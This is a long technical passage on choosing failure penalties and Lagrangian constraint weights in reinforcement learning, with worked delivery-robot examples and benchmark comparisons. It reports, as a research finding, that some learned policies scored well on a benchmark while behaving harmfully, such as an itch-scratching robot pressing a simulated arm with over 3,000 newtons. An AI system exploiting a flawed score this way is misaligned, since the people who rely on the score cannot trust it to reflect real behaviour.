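A system that learns from experience has the same difficulty. On route C with D = 200, failures add an average of 2 to the total, but 99 runs in 100 add nothing and the remaining one adds 200. The average over a small batch of runs is therefore mostly noise. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true value takes about 10,000 runs. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and D = 20,000, the average is still 2, but the same precision takes about a million runs.

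Even with a limit on the probability of failure, someone has to estimate the failure rate to know whether the system meets the limit. With a hand-set penalty, the designer has to repeat that measurement for every weight in the search. Testing a single weight takes 30,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 10,000 runs.

A learning system can also settle on a policy that isn't the best one for the weight it was given. The walking robot of Bohez and colleagues stood still at a weight of 0.003, which gives an average reward of about −0.16 per step. In another experiment, the same kind of robot walked at 0.55 metres per second with a power penalty of 143 watts. At a weight of 0.003, that walk would have earned 0.55 − 0.003 × 143 = 0.12 per step, so standing still was probably not the best policy.

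When a robot won't move, the designer can't tell whether the penalty weight is too high or the training went wrong. Roy and colleagues describe the practical task as finding a reward that leads a particular algorithm to a satisfactory policy. That reward may differ from the one whose best policy is satisfactory. Changing the algorithm or training for longer may therefore require new weights.

### How often may a car crash?

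Every weight implies some tolerance for failure, which a designer can calculate but often doesn't. Knox and colleagues did so for nine published driving rewards. For each one, they compared a successful drive, a drive that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. People would rank the successful drive first and the crash last, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher total than the parked car. With the CARLA reward, for example, a successful drive of one kilometre earned 1,003 points, the crash 501 and the parked car 0, because half a drive earned half the points and the crash penalty subtracted almost nothing.

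The other two rewards ranked the outcomes correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how often the car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Isele and colleagues had designed one of them for crossing a road junction. It deducts 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, deducts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. By Knox and colleagues' estimate, a successful crossing earns 0.8, a crash halfway earns −10.1, and waiting until time runs out earns −1. If p is the share of crossings that succeed, driving and waiting are equally good when

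0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.835. The car should therefore drive even if almost one crossing in six ends in a crash. At about 20 metres per crossing, that is one crash every 110 metres.

The strictest of the nine rewards, by Cai and colleagues, allowed one crash per 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that. Isele and colleagues would have needed a collision penalty of about 90,000 instead of 10 to make waiting the better choice until the car crashed less than once per 1,000 kilometres.

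These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and they leave out the discounting that nearly all of the projects used in training. The cars drove only in simulations, and one of the seven rewards that ranked a crash above parking was for a racing game, where that ranking may be acceptable. All nine rewards still gave the highest total to a drive without a crash. A low penalty matters when the car can't eliminate the risk of a crash and has to decide how much risk to accept, which is the normal situation on a road.

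A higher penalty can also prevent the car from learning to drive. Early in training, a car might crash on half of its crossings. With the reward of Isele and colleagues, it then earns an average of −4.65 for driving and −1 for waiting, so the reward favors waiting. Once the car succeeds 99% of the time, the same penalty gives it little incentive to become safer, because cutting its remaining crashes by 90% raises its average reward only from 0.69 to 0.79. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

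### Tuning in practice

Knox and colleagues also asked research teams how they had chosen their rewards. Eight replied, and all had started with a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove well enough. A reward tuned this way suits the algorithm and training time that the team used while tuning. Knox and colleagues suspect that teams then usually train the final system for longer, under conditions in which they haven't tested the reward.

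Interest in the problem has grown since then, but trial and error is still the normal method. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes an experiment in which 11 practitioners chose between reward functions on behalf of someone else. It tested whether a numerical measure of agreement with that person's preferences would help them choose. The researchers looked for reward functions that differed in magnitude, scale or range, and used a small simulated world in which an earlier study had found that practitioners struggle to design rewards.

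Language models now do much of the searching for good rewards. A model writes a reward as a short program, the system trains a policy with it, and the model revises the program based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and reports that their rewards typically perform far better than those written by people. In one round of a method called Eureka, the model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. The success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

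Most of these programs are still weighted sums. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* finds that additional rounds bring less and less improvement, probably because the models mainly adjust the coefficients and seldom change the structure. Automation has reduced the designer's work on each attempt, but a search still takes many attempts. A full search in the paper's experiments used 40 training runs.

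A faster search also reaches the flaws in the target sooner. In the same study, a policy for a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the patient's simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and both had co-written the study. More tuning against the same score would not have corrected this behaviour, because the score didn't measure it properly.

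### Relaxing a requirement without saying so

Ramirez and colleagues also object to penalties for a reason that would apply even if tuning were easy. When a designer replaces a limit with a weight, the required level disappears from the objective. Someone can then relax the requirement by lowering the weight, and the change looks like routine tuning.

If an engineer changes the delivery robot's D from 112 to 111 in a settings file, the robot loses ten times as many parcels, but a colleague reviewing the change sees a number fall by less than 1%. With a limit on the probability of failure, the engineer would have to change 1% to 10% to get the same result, and a manager or a customer could understand that change and object to it.

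Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must treat two groups equally. Its developers lower the fairness penalty, gain some accuracy, and report only the accuracy. They break no stated rule, because the objective set no limit on the difference between the groups. If the developers state a limit instead, others can check whether the finished system meets it.

The driving rewards support this argument. No team had to write down that it would accept a crash every kilometre, and Knox and colleagues found these rates only by calculating them. Only one of the ten papers they studied most closely fully described its reward, discount factor, time step length and the conditions that ended a drive, so they had to ask the researchers about the other nine.

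A company that uses a penalty can still disclose its failure rate. For example, it can train its robot with a weight of 200, publish a target of at most 1% lost parcels, and report the measured rate every month. That makes it just as accountable as a company that puts the limit into the objective. Someone has to measure the result in either case, because even a system trained with a limit may, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, meet the requirement on its training data and break it on new data. The advantage of the limit is that the required level is already written down.

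### When moderate tuning is enough

Ramirez and colleagues concede that fixed penalties often work well enough. Moderate tuning may produce an acceptable balance, and the designer can keep using familiar software. A penalty may also describe the aim better than a limit does when no clear line separates acceptable from unacceptable results. For instance, a designer who wants a robot to move smoothly may have no particular level of smoothness in mind.

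They answer that an acceptable balance is not enough when a requirement is non-negotiable. But a designer can tune a penalty until the system meets such a requirement, and then check that it does. This is practical if training takes little compute, failures are common enough to count, and only one or two weights need setting. The digit-recognition network met these conditions, and so did Roy and colleagues' character when it only had to look at the marker.

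The plateaus that make a weight hard to find can then help keep it valid when costs or risks change. At D = 200, the delivery robot stays on route C until the costs of all routes rise by more than 80% or the risks on all of them fall by more than 44%. A company that measures its losses regularly and reviews the weight when prices or equipment change may never need a more elaborate method.

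## When is a very large penalty enough?

Instead of searching for the right penalty, a designer may set a very large one, expecting that the system will then never fail. This works if the system can avoid failure with certainty and the designer wants it to do so however much reward it must give up. If every policy carries some risk, a very large penalty makes the system give up almost any amount of reward for a tiny reduction in that risk.

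### When the system can always avoid failure

Massiani and colleagues study systems without randomness, such as their robot on a shelf. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, which for the robot is every position on the shelf. From any state outside the kernel, every policy eventually fails. A robot that has fallen off the shelf but hasn't hit the ground yet is in such a state.

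Suppose failure always follows within some fixed time of leaving the kernel. Massiani and colleagues prove that there is then a finite penalty above which every optimal policy that starts in the kernel stays there and earns as much as any policy that never fails. They call a value function (the best total reward available from each state) with these properties a safe value function.

A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty D, so raising D lowers only the totals of policies that can fail. Once those totals are all below the best safe total, raising D further can't change which policy is optimal. With the short fall, the shelf robot's threshold is about 4.4, so it behaves the same way at D = 5 and at D = 5,000.

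The problem is then equivalent to an ordinary MDP without the unsafe actions. Massiani and colleagues point out that this is not true if the designer allows some risk, because a huge penalty leaves the permitted risk unused. For example, it makes the delivery robot take route C every time, even if the company would accept a 5% failure rate.

Thomas and colleagues find a sufficient penalty by comparing the best result of an unsafe action with the worst result of a safe one. The unsafe action earns at most the highest reward for H steps and then incurs the penalty at every step. The safe action earns at least the lowest reward forever. If rewards range from 0 to 1, γ is 0.9 and H is 20, any penalty above about 7.2 per step is enough. The designer needs to know only the range of rewards and how quickly failure follows an unsafe action, and the algorithm updates the range from the rewards it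 observes. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) uses the same argument for systems that learn only from recorded data.

The other rewards strongly affect how large the penalty has to be. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that fails if it crashes into a planet or drifts out of radio range. If it earns a reward only for holding the right orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns a reward for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can also collect that reward on its way to failure. If it loses reward for high speeds and for using its thruster, the penalty has to be 136, because avoiding failure may require both. Removing such reward terms can therefore be an alternative to raising the penalty.

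If the designer can identify the unsafe actions, a program called a safety filter can block them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on simulated tasks and found no safety violations during training, and final performance at least as good as that of systems trained without a filter. A penalty doesn't prevent violations during training, because most systems that learn by trial and error have to fail a few times before they learn to avoid failure.

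### When some risk remains

If every policy sometimes fails, raising the penalty D increases every policy's total, and increases it fastest for the policies that fail most. Kolobov and colleagues prove that once D exceeds some finite threshold, a planner that minimises cost plus penalty follows the priority rule, putting success first and cost second.

A large enough penalty D makes the safest choice optimal because a finite MDP has a finite number of deterministic policies, so there is a gap in failure probability between the safest policies and the next safest. Once D is large enough, the expected penalty avoided by choosing a safest policy exceeds any possible saving in cost. The delivery robot with routes A, B and C always takes C when D is above 111.1. When several policies are equally safe, a large penalty may choose differently from the priority rule of Kolobov and colleagues, because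 the penalised total includes the running costs of failed runs and the priority rule leaves them out.

They tested the idea on 21 benchmark problems from planning competitions, six about stacking blocks that can explode and 15 about driving. Most had unavoidable dead ends. They looked at each problem, guessed a reasonable penalty, and found that D = 500 gave a policy that was optimal under the priority rule in all 21. Planning with the penalty was at least ten times faster than applying the priority rule directly, which requires solving one problem for the success probability and another for the cost.

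When Kolobov and colleagues raised the penalty D to 500 million, the planner's solving time changed by a factor of at most 1.5. This was because the planner used heuristics that immediately recognised most dead ends and gave them a cost of D. Without such heuristics, a planner may have to raise its cost estimate for a dead end by 1 at a time, which takes 500 updates for D = 500 and 500 million updates for the larger penalty. When they switched the heuristics off, the solving time rose by orders of magnitude.

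They knew that 500 was large enough because they had also solved the problems under the priority rule. They write that they "do not know of a principled way to choose D", although they find a suitable value easy to guess by inspecting the problem. Their benchmarks support this, but a guess that works on 21 small problems may not work on another.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, later gave a formula for a penalty that is large enough:

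sufficient penalty = (r_max − r_min) × T / K

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest one-step rewards. T is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish a run from any state. K measures how much the system's choices affect its safety. Each pair of policies has a state where their success probabilities differ most, and K is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

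Choosing a safer policy can add at most (r_max − r_min) × T to the cost, and it lowers the probability of failure by at least K. The extra cost per unit of risk removed is therefore at most (r_max − r_min) × T / K, and the formula follows from this bound.

Suppose the delivery robot's cost is 1 per minute, so that r_max is 0 and r_min is −1. The longest route, C, takes 20 minutes, so T is 20. Routes B and C have the closest failure probabilities, four percentage points apart, so K is 0.04. The sufficient penalty is 1 × 20/0.04 = 500. The robot takes its safest route at any penalty D above 111.1, which contradicts the paper's further claim that any penalty smaller than the sufficient one leads to an unsafe policy.

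Calculating T and K requires knowing how long every policy takes and how often it succeeds. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues therefore have the system use a rougher penalty, equal to the gap between its highest and lowest estimates of the total reward from any state. This amounts to setting K to 1, which is correct only if nothing is random. Otherwise the penalty may start too low, though it grows as accidents lower the estimates.

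In a simulated task where a robot steers past obstacles to a goal, this rule led to far fewer failures than three standard methods, but also lower total rewards. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) use the same gap in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* and point out that it adds no new settings to tune.

### Paying 480 for a tenth of a percentage point

Suppose the delivery company adds a fourth route, E, on which a guard walks beside the robot. Route E costs 500 and fails 0.9% of the time, while route C costs 20 and fails 1% of the time.

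| Option | D = 1,000 | D = 100,000 | D = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 110 | 10,010 | 100,010 |
| Route B | 68 | 5,018 | 50,018 |
| Route C | 30 | 1,020 | 10,020 |
| Route E | 509 | 1,400 | 9,500 |

Route E adds 480 to the cost and lowers the failure probability by 0.001, so the robot prefers E to C whenever D exceeds 480/0.001 = 480,000. If it takes E, the company spends an extra 480,000 over 1,000 deliveries to save one parcel on average. Under the priority rule, the robot always chooses E, even if the guard costs a million or lowers the risk by only a millionth.

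A designer may not notice this problem in advance. With only the first three routes, the robot takes C at both D = 200 and D = 1,000,000, so the larger value looks harmless. The difference appears only once the company adds route E. Adding E also raises T to 500 and lowers K to 0.001, which increases the sufficient penalty under the formula of Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues from 500 to 500,000.

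The measured difference in failure rates may even be an error. If the company estimates the rates from test runs, it needs about 75,000 runs on each route to clearly distinguish 1% from 0.9% (a gap of two standard errors). With fewer runs, the priority rule may choose the expensive route because it had a few lucky trips.

The same thing can happen when failure is avoidable. Suppose the company could close the streets for each delivery, at a cost of 10,000, and never lose a parcel. The robot would choose this option at any D above about 1.06 million. When Massiani and colleagues say that larger penalties do no harm, they are comparing the resulting policy only with others that never fail. They expect penalties to harm performance when no policy can guarantee safety.

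Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, object that priority rules don't really establish a compromise between cost and success. They prefer a utility-based criterion, under which a large enough saving can outweigh a small loss of success. The priority rule still makes sense for the Everest climbers in Kolobov and colleagues' example, who would accept almost any expense to improve their chance of survival, but few delivery companies would do the same to improve the chance that a parcel arrives.

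### Refusing to act

In the examples so far, staying in the depot counts as a failure, so a huge penalty never keeps the robot there. But many designers penalise only accidents. Suppose an undelivered parcel costs the company 100 and D applies only when the robot has an accident. Route C is then worth taking only if 20 + 0.01D is below 100, which means D is below 8,000. At any higher penalty, every route has a higher total than staying in the depot, so the robot never delivers anything.

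A strict limit on failure can have a similar effect if inaction is safe. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) simulates a ship that tries to reach port without hitting an island or the river bank. The ship can also anchor permanently in shallow water, which counts as safe.

| Required safety | Reaches port | Anchors for good | Hits the island or leaves the river |
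|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 66.9% | 0% | 33.1% |
| 85% | 40.1% | 44.9% | 15% |
| 95% | 8.3% | 86.7% | 5% |

Raising the required safety from 85% to 95% lowers the ship's probability of failure by ten percentage points and its probability of success by 32. Raising the penalty for accidents also tends to make both failure and success less likely, but it doesn't specify a level of safety at which to stop.

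Learning systems also stop acting when penalties are large, as Wainwright and Eckersley's agents did. But Weights & Biases notes that when fragile patterns are in the way, a safe agent may have to give up and complete only half of its task. A designer therefore can't conclude that the penalty is too high just because an agent stops halfway.

### Slow and unstable learning

Even when a very large penalty makes the right policy optimal, a system may take longer to find that policy. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid with a pool of lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. Similarly, Thomas and colleagues found that a larger penalty led to substantially fewer violations while simulated robots were training, but the robots took longer to earn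 high rewards.

Learning can also fail altogether. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tried several penalties for breaking a safety constraint in a standard training method. Results were best with a penalty of 0.1, and training did not converge with penalties above 1, only ten times that value.

One reason is that a large penalty makes all the other costs small by comparison. At D = 1,000,000, route C has a total cost of 10,020, of which only 20 comes from driving. A neural network that estimates this total to within 1% may be off by 100, which is five times the driving cost. It can still learn that accidents are bad, but it can't reliably distinguish a short safe route from a long one.

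Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and suggest using the smallest penalty that is large enough. Their proof assumes exact values for every state. In a neural network, the same parameters determine the estimates for many states, so lowering the estimate for a doomed state can also lower the estimates for nearby safe states. They leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

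Another difficulty is that many learning algorithms reward the system for choosing at random, which helps it explore. The weight on this reward is called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that with this reward, no finite penalty makes the optimal policy completely safe, because that policy gives every action some probability. Suppose a system has one safe and one unsafe action, and the penalty makes the unsafe one worth 10 less. At a temperature of 1, the system chooses the unsafe action about 0.0045% of the time. If it faces this choice 10,000 times, it has a 36% chance of failing at least once. At a temperature of 5, it chooses the unsafe action 12% of the time.

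A larger penalty lowers these probabilities but never makes them zero. Engineers can avoid this problem by having the system always take its most probable action after training. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues prove that this policy is safe in a deterministic environment if the penalty is above a finite threshold, which rises with the temperature.

Their experiments also show a benefit of randomness that a large penalty alone doesn't provide. If nothing in the model is random, walking along the edge of a cliff is as safe as walking far from it, so even an infinite penalty doesn't favour staying farther away. If the system acts at random, staying farther away is safer, because fewer of its actions are safe near the edge. They trained a simulated pendulum to lean as far as possible towards an angle from which it could not recover, with a penalty of 90 for falling past horizontal. At higher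 temperatures it learned to stay closer to upright, and after training it withstood much stronger disturbances.

Too much of this caution can again lead to inaction. In a test with a hopping robot and a penalty of 500, raising the temperature made the robot more resistant to disturbances but slower. In some training runs, the robot learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

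## Can the system find the right weight itself?

A very large penalty leaves the delivery robot's 5% failure allowance unused, and finding a smaller one by hand takes many training runs. The designer can instead state the limit and have the training program adjust the weight. The program raises the weight when the system fails more often than the limit permits and lowers it when the system fails less often:

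new λ = λ + η × (F(π) − δ), but never below zero

The step size η sets how far each correction moves the weight λ. Between corrections, the system improves its policy as if λ were an ordinary penalty. Researchers call these methods Lagrangian or primal-dual, because the weight they search for is the Lagrange multiplier.

### Nine steps with the delivery robot

Suppose the limit is 5%, the step size is 1,000 and the weight starts at 100. At every step, a planner finds the best route for the current weight, which is route A if the weight is below 111.1 and route C if it is above. Route A's failure probability is five percentage points over the limit, so taking it raises the weight by 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. Route C's is four points under, so taking it lowers the weight by 40.

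| Step | Weight | Route | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | A | +50 |
| 2 | 150 | C | −40 |
| 3 | 110 | A | +50 |
| 4 | 160 | C | −40 |
| 5 | 120 | C | −40 |
| 6 | 80 | A | +50 |
| 7 | 130 | C | −40 |
| 8 | 90 | A | +50 |
| 9 | 140 | C | −40 |

The weight is then back at 100, and the cycle repeats. Over the nine steps the robot takes A four times and C five times, so its average failure probability is exactly 5% and its average cost is 15.56, the same as for the best random draw. But the current policy breaks the limit at four of the nine steps, so an engineer who stops the training at a random step and installs the latest policy has a 4/9 chance of getting a robot that loses 10% of its parcels.

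A smaller step size doesn't stop the switching. With a step size of 100, the weight ends up in a cycle between 108 and 116, and the robot still takes A at four of every nine steps. The weight is closer to the multiplier, but the policy still isn't any closer to the right mixture because the planner only returns A or C.

The weight can also overshoot. If it starts at zero, the robot stays in the depot, which counts as certain failure, and the weight jumps to 950. The robot then takes route C 21 times before the weight falls below 111.1 again. If the limit is 0.5%, even route C is half a percentage point over, so the weight rises by 5 at every step indefinitely. Solving a linear programme would show that no policy meets the limit, but here the designer has to notice that the weight isn't settling.

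### Which should change slowly, the policy or the weight?

A learning system normally changes its policy a little at a time instead of solving the whole problem at each step, so the designer has to choose how fast the policy and the multiplier each change. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2019) let the policy change quickly and the multiplier slowly. They prove that their method converges to a policy that meets the limit, assuming, among other things, that a system trained only to reduce the constrained quantity could never get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit.

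In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári argues for the opposite order. If the multiplier moves slowly, the policy has time to become the best one for each weight, which is usually deterministic, so the robot switches routes endlessly. If the policy moves slowly, the multiplier can react before the policy reaches an extreme. Suppose the robot takes route A 60% of the time and so fails 6.4% of the time. A fast multiplier soon climbs well above 111.1, and the robot starts taking A less often. Once the share of A drops below 4/9, the multiplier falls and the share rises again. As the policy's steps shrink, the share settles at 4/9.

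Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the system should take a costly action as rarely as possible but at least half the time. When the policy's steps shrank faster than the multiplier's, the probability of the costly action settled at 1/2. When he swapped the step sizes, the multiplier converged, but the policy kept swinging between always and never taking the action. He writes that "pretty much all" the papers that use two speeds choose the second arrangement. He concedes that the first converged slowly, with worrying oscillations, and that he hadn't seen a complete analysis of it.

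The simulation doesn't refute the proof by Tessler and colleagues. Such proofs normally require the best policy to change smoothly with the weight, but the robot's best policy jumps from A to C at a single weight. A reward for choosing at random would remove the jump. If the temperature were 1 and route B were excluded, the robot would take A exactly 4/9 of the time at a weight of about 113.6, and a slowly updated multiplier could settle there.

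### Averaging and damping

The simplest remedy for oscillation is to save every policy produced during training and draw one at random before each run. For the robot, drawing one of the nine policies in the cycle gives exactly the right mixture. Ding and colleagues prove for one of their algorithms that the average violation shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so a hundred times as many steps reduce the bound to a tenth. This guarantee doesn't cover the final policy. If the policies are neural networks, the designer has to store many of them, and an operator who refuses to let the robot choose at random can't use this remedy.

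*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the oscillation as a control engineering problem. The usual method sets the multiplier from a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. A heater controlled this way keeps getting hotter while the room is too cold, and starts to cool only after the room is too warm. In one of the paper's training runs, with a simulated four-legged robot, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout, a quarter of a cycle apart.

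Their remedy adds two terms to the sum:

λ = K_I × (sum of past violations) + K_P × (current violation) + K_D × (latest rise in cost)

The K_P term responds to a violation at once and disappears when the violation ends. The K_D term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit.

The analysis behind this remedy also explains why constrained MDPs are prone to oscillation. It models training as a mass on a spring, with friction that comes from the curvature of the cost and the constraint. For the delivery robot, cost and failure probability are both linear in the probability of taking route A, so the curvature is zero and only the K_P term provides friction to slow the swings.

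Stooke and colleagues tested several simulated robots with a wide range of K_I values. Adding the K_P term reduced total violations in all four environments they examined most closely, unless K_I was so high that its term dominated. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillation, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

The right step sizes, like the right weight, depend on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards are ten times larger, the right multiplier is also ten times larger, and a controller with unchanged settings behaves as if its step sizes had been divided by ten. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. Learning was then nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

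An older remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty on the square of the gap between the failure probability and the limit. Suppose the delivery robot's weight is 100, and the planner minimises

C(π) + 100 × (F(π) − 0.05) + 5,000 × (F(π) − 0.05)²

Without the squared term, the robot would always take A and fail 10% of the time. With it, the best policy is a mixture that fails 5.11% of the time. One standard update then adds 10,000 times the remaining excess over the 5% limit, 0.0011, to the weight, raising it from 100 to 111.1. At that weight, the only optimum is the mixture that fails exactly 5% of the time. An ordinary MDP planner can't minimise the squared term, just as it can't minimise a penalty on the excess alone, but a learning system can, because it estimates the policy's failure probability from batches of runs.

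For some methods, researchers have proved that the final policy itself converges. Ding and colleagues give an "optimistic" algorithm that first predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses the gradients at that predicted point to make the real update. They prove that the squared distance to the solution shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. On a random problem with 20 states and five actions, the optimistic version converged at every setting they tried, while the plain version failed at one. The proof assumes that each policy's exact values are available, and Ding and colleagues leave large networks and estimates from samples to future work.

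### Penalising only the runs that exceed a limit

In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) penalize only runs whose total cost exceeds the limit. To track this, their system includes the cost so far in the state. In their example, the average cost may be at most 4. Two routes earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, and a third earns 3 at a cost of 3. A Lagrangian penalty subtracts the weight λ times the cost from the reward of all three routes, so the third becomes the best only when 3 − 3λ > 8 − 5λ, which means λ > 2.5. If only the two routes over the limit incur the penalty, any λ above 1 is enough.

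Jiang and colleagues prove that every weight above some threshold gives a policy that meets the limit on average cost, but the policy may be more cautious than necessary. In the example, the system could take a costly route half the time and earn 5.5 on average without breaking the limit. Each method's safe policy earns 4, and would earn less if the example didn't force the system to take each costly route at least 10% of the time.

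Penalising only the runs that exceed the limit helps with fuel or battery use, where some runs stay within the limit and others don't. It adds nothing when the limit is on the probability of failure. A successful run counts as 0 and a failed run as 1, so only failed runs exceed a limit of 0.05, and the method is the same as penalising failure.

### Learned weights against fixed ones

Early methods searched for the weight from outside the learning algorithm. In 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki limited the probability of entering an error state by adjusting a weight between value and risk. Geibel (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, extended this to other limits and compared it with linear programming on 20 random MDPs of up to 50 states. The results were similar, which surprised him because only linear programming can produce randomised policies, but he found that its policies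 rarely used randomness in these problems. He added that the difference can be large in a handcrafted problem, as it is for the delivery robot.

Researchers who trained neural networks then moved the adjustment into the training itself. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) calculate a new multiplier from scratch at every update. CPO also limits how far the policy may move in one update. Achiam and colleagues took this limit from an earlier algorithm, TRPO, whose designers had chosen a limit over a penalty. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that no single penalty coefficient worked well across different problems, or even throughout one problem, because conditions change as the system learns.

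Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued reward and accumulated huge constraint costs. With a weight of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. CPO kept the cost close to the limit. A version with a gradually adjusted multiplier also did so at first, but its cost rose sharply around the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the multiplier was too low for its new ability.

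CPO has a guaranteed bound on how far each update can exceed the limit, but the bound is loose. It is √(2κ) × γε / (1 − γ)², where κ is the permitted change in the policy and ε measures how much the new policy's choices can change future cost in any one state. With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 140, which is more than the largest possible total discounted cost of 100 when each step costs at most 1.

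Tessler and colleagues tested their slowly adjusted multiplier on a rover in a grid, where shorter paths passed more rocks. Their method learned faster and more steadily than a standard Lagrangian method when the probability of a crash was limited to 1% and when it was limited to 50%. They also trained six simulated robots to move forward while keeping their average motor force below 25% of the maximum.

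| Robot | Force, fixed weight 0.1 | Reward, fixed weight 0.1 | Force, learned weight | Reward, learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8% | 17 | 24.0% | 73 |
| Walker | 13.6% | 824 | 25.2% | 592 |
| Hopper | 15.7% | 866 | 26.0% | 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.5% | 1,152 | 24.3% | 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 13.9% | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1,547 |
| Ant | 16.6% | 1,012 | 15.2% | 1,032 |

With the same fixed weight, two robots exceeded the limit and a third earned no reward. With the learned weight, three of the six robots stayed within the limit and the other three slightly exceeded it, without separate tuning. The learned weight also did badly on the walker, which met the limit and earned 3,364 without any penalty.

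In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals or move objects while avoiding hazards. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) used it to compare several methods in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and CPO did poorly against simple Lagrangian ones. This overturned an earlier result, according to *Safety Gym*, OpenAI's blog post about the release. The reversal is a reason for caution about any new method that performs best in its own developers' tests.

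### How well do current methods respect the limit?

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compares 12 methods on nine tasks from Safety Gym's successor, with an average cost limit of 25 per run. The paper's own method, also called CSPO, adjusts a multiplier in the usual way and adds a correction whenever the policy breaks the limit. The correction aims to cover a chosen fraction of the shortest distance back to the limit, which depends on how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy. If the cost is 6 over the limit and falls by 2 for each unit of change in the policy, that distance is 3 units. If the cost falls by only 0.5 per unit, the distance is 12 units.

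The table covers the six methods with results for every task. The costs are averages over the last 100 rounds of training.

| Method | How it enforces the limit | Tasks over the limit | Highest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO (2026) | multiplier plus scaled correction | 0 of 9 | 24.5 |
| EPO (2024) | learned penalty | 1 of 9 | 25.2 |
| C-TRPO (2025) | restricted policy updates | 3 of 9 | 34.8 |
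| PPO-Lag (2019) | plain multiplier | 4 of 9 | 30.5 |
| CPPO-PID (2020) | multiplier with damping | 4 of 9 | 32.7 |
| IPO (2020) | barrier near the limit | 8 of 9 | 34.7 |

Some of these violations are tiny. In two of its four violations, CPPO-PID, the method of Stooke and colleagues, had average costs of 25.1 and 25.3. The C-TRPO result is more surprising because, according to *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), C-TRPO changes how it measures the distance between policies so that it can choose only safe updates. This depends on how accurately the system estimates costs, and on the task where a simulated car has to press buttons, C-TRPO's average cost was 39% over the limit.

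On most tasks, CSPO also earned the highest reward of any method that stayed within the limit. On the half-cheetah, however, it earned 2,008, while CPPO-PID earned 2,798, also within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues set the strength of the correction separately for walking and navigation tasks, so some tuning remains, though they also propose a rule that sets it automatically.

Even CSPO breaks the limit during training. On three walking tasks, it took about two to seven rounds on average to get back under the limit after a violation, and longer where the cost was more sensitive to the policy. These violations are harmless in a simulator but could be serious for a robot learning in a real warehouse.

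These benchmarks also test how well a method controls a frequent, easily measured cost, rather than a rare failure. In the navigation tasks, a run continues after the robot enters a hazard, so a policy can meet a limit of 25 and still enter hazards on every run. The results are weaker evidence about a limit of one crash in a thousand runs, because most batches of training data would contain no crash and would provide little information for adjusting the multiplier.

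### Who sets the limit?

Packt Hub quotes OpenAI's case for constraints: "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". A human still has to select the threshold, as Ray and colleagues note. They argue that this is easier than selecting a weight, because nobody can check before training which weight corresponds to a given safety requirement.

A designer may not know which limits are achievable. The method of Ding and colleagues can search for an achievable limit during training by relaxing the original one until relaxing it further would do more harm than good. They tested it on a robot that had to divide its time between three areas, with initial minimum times for two of them that could not both be met. An algorithm with fixed limits produced a policy that neglected the main area entirely, while the version that could relax the limits produced a policy that covered all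 three.

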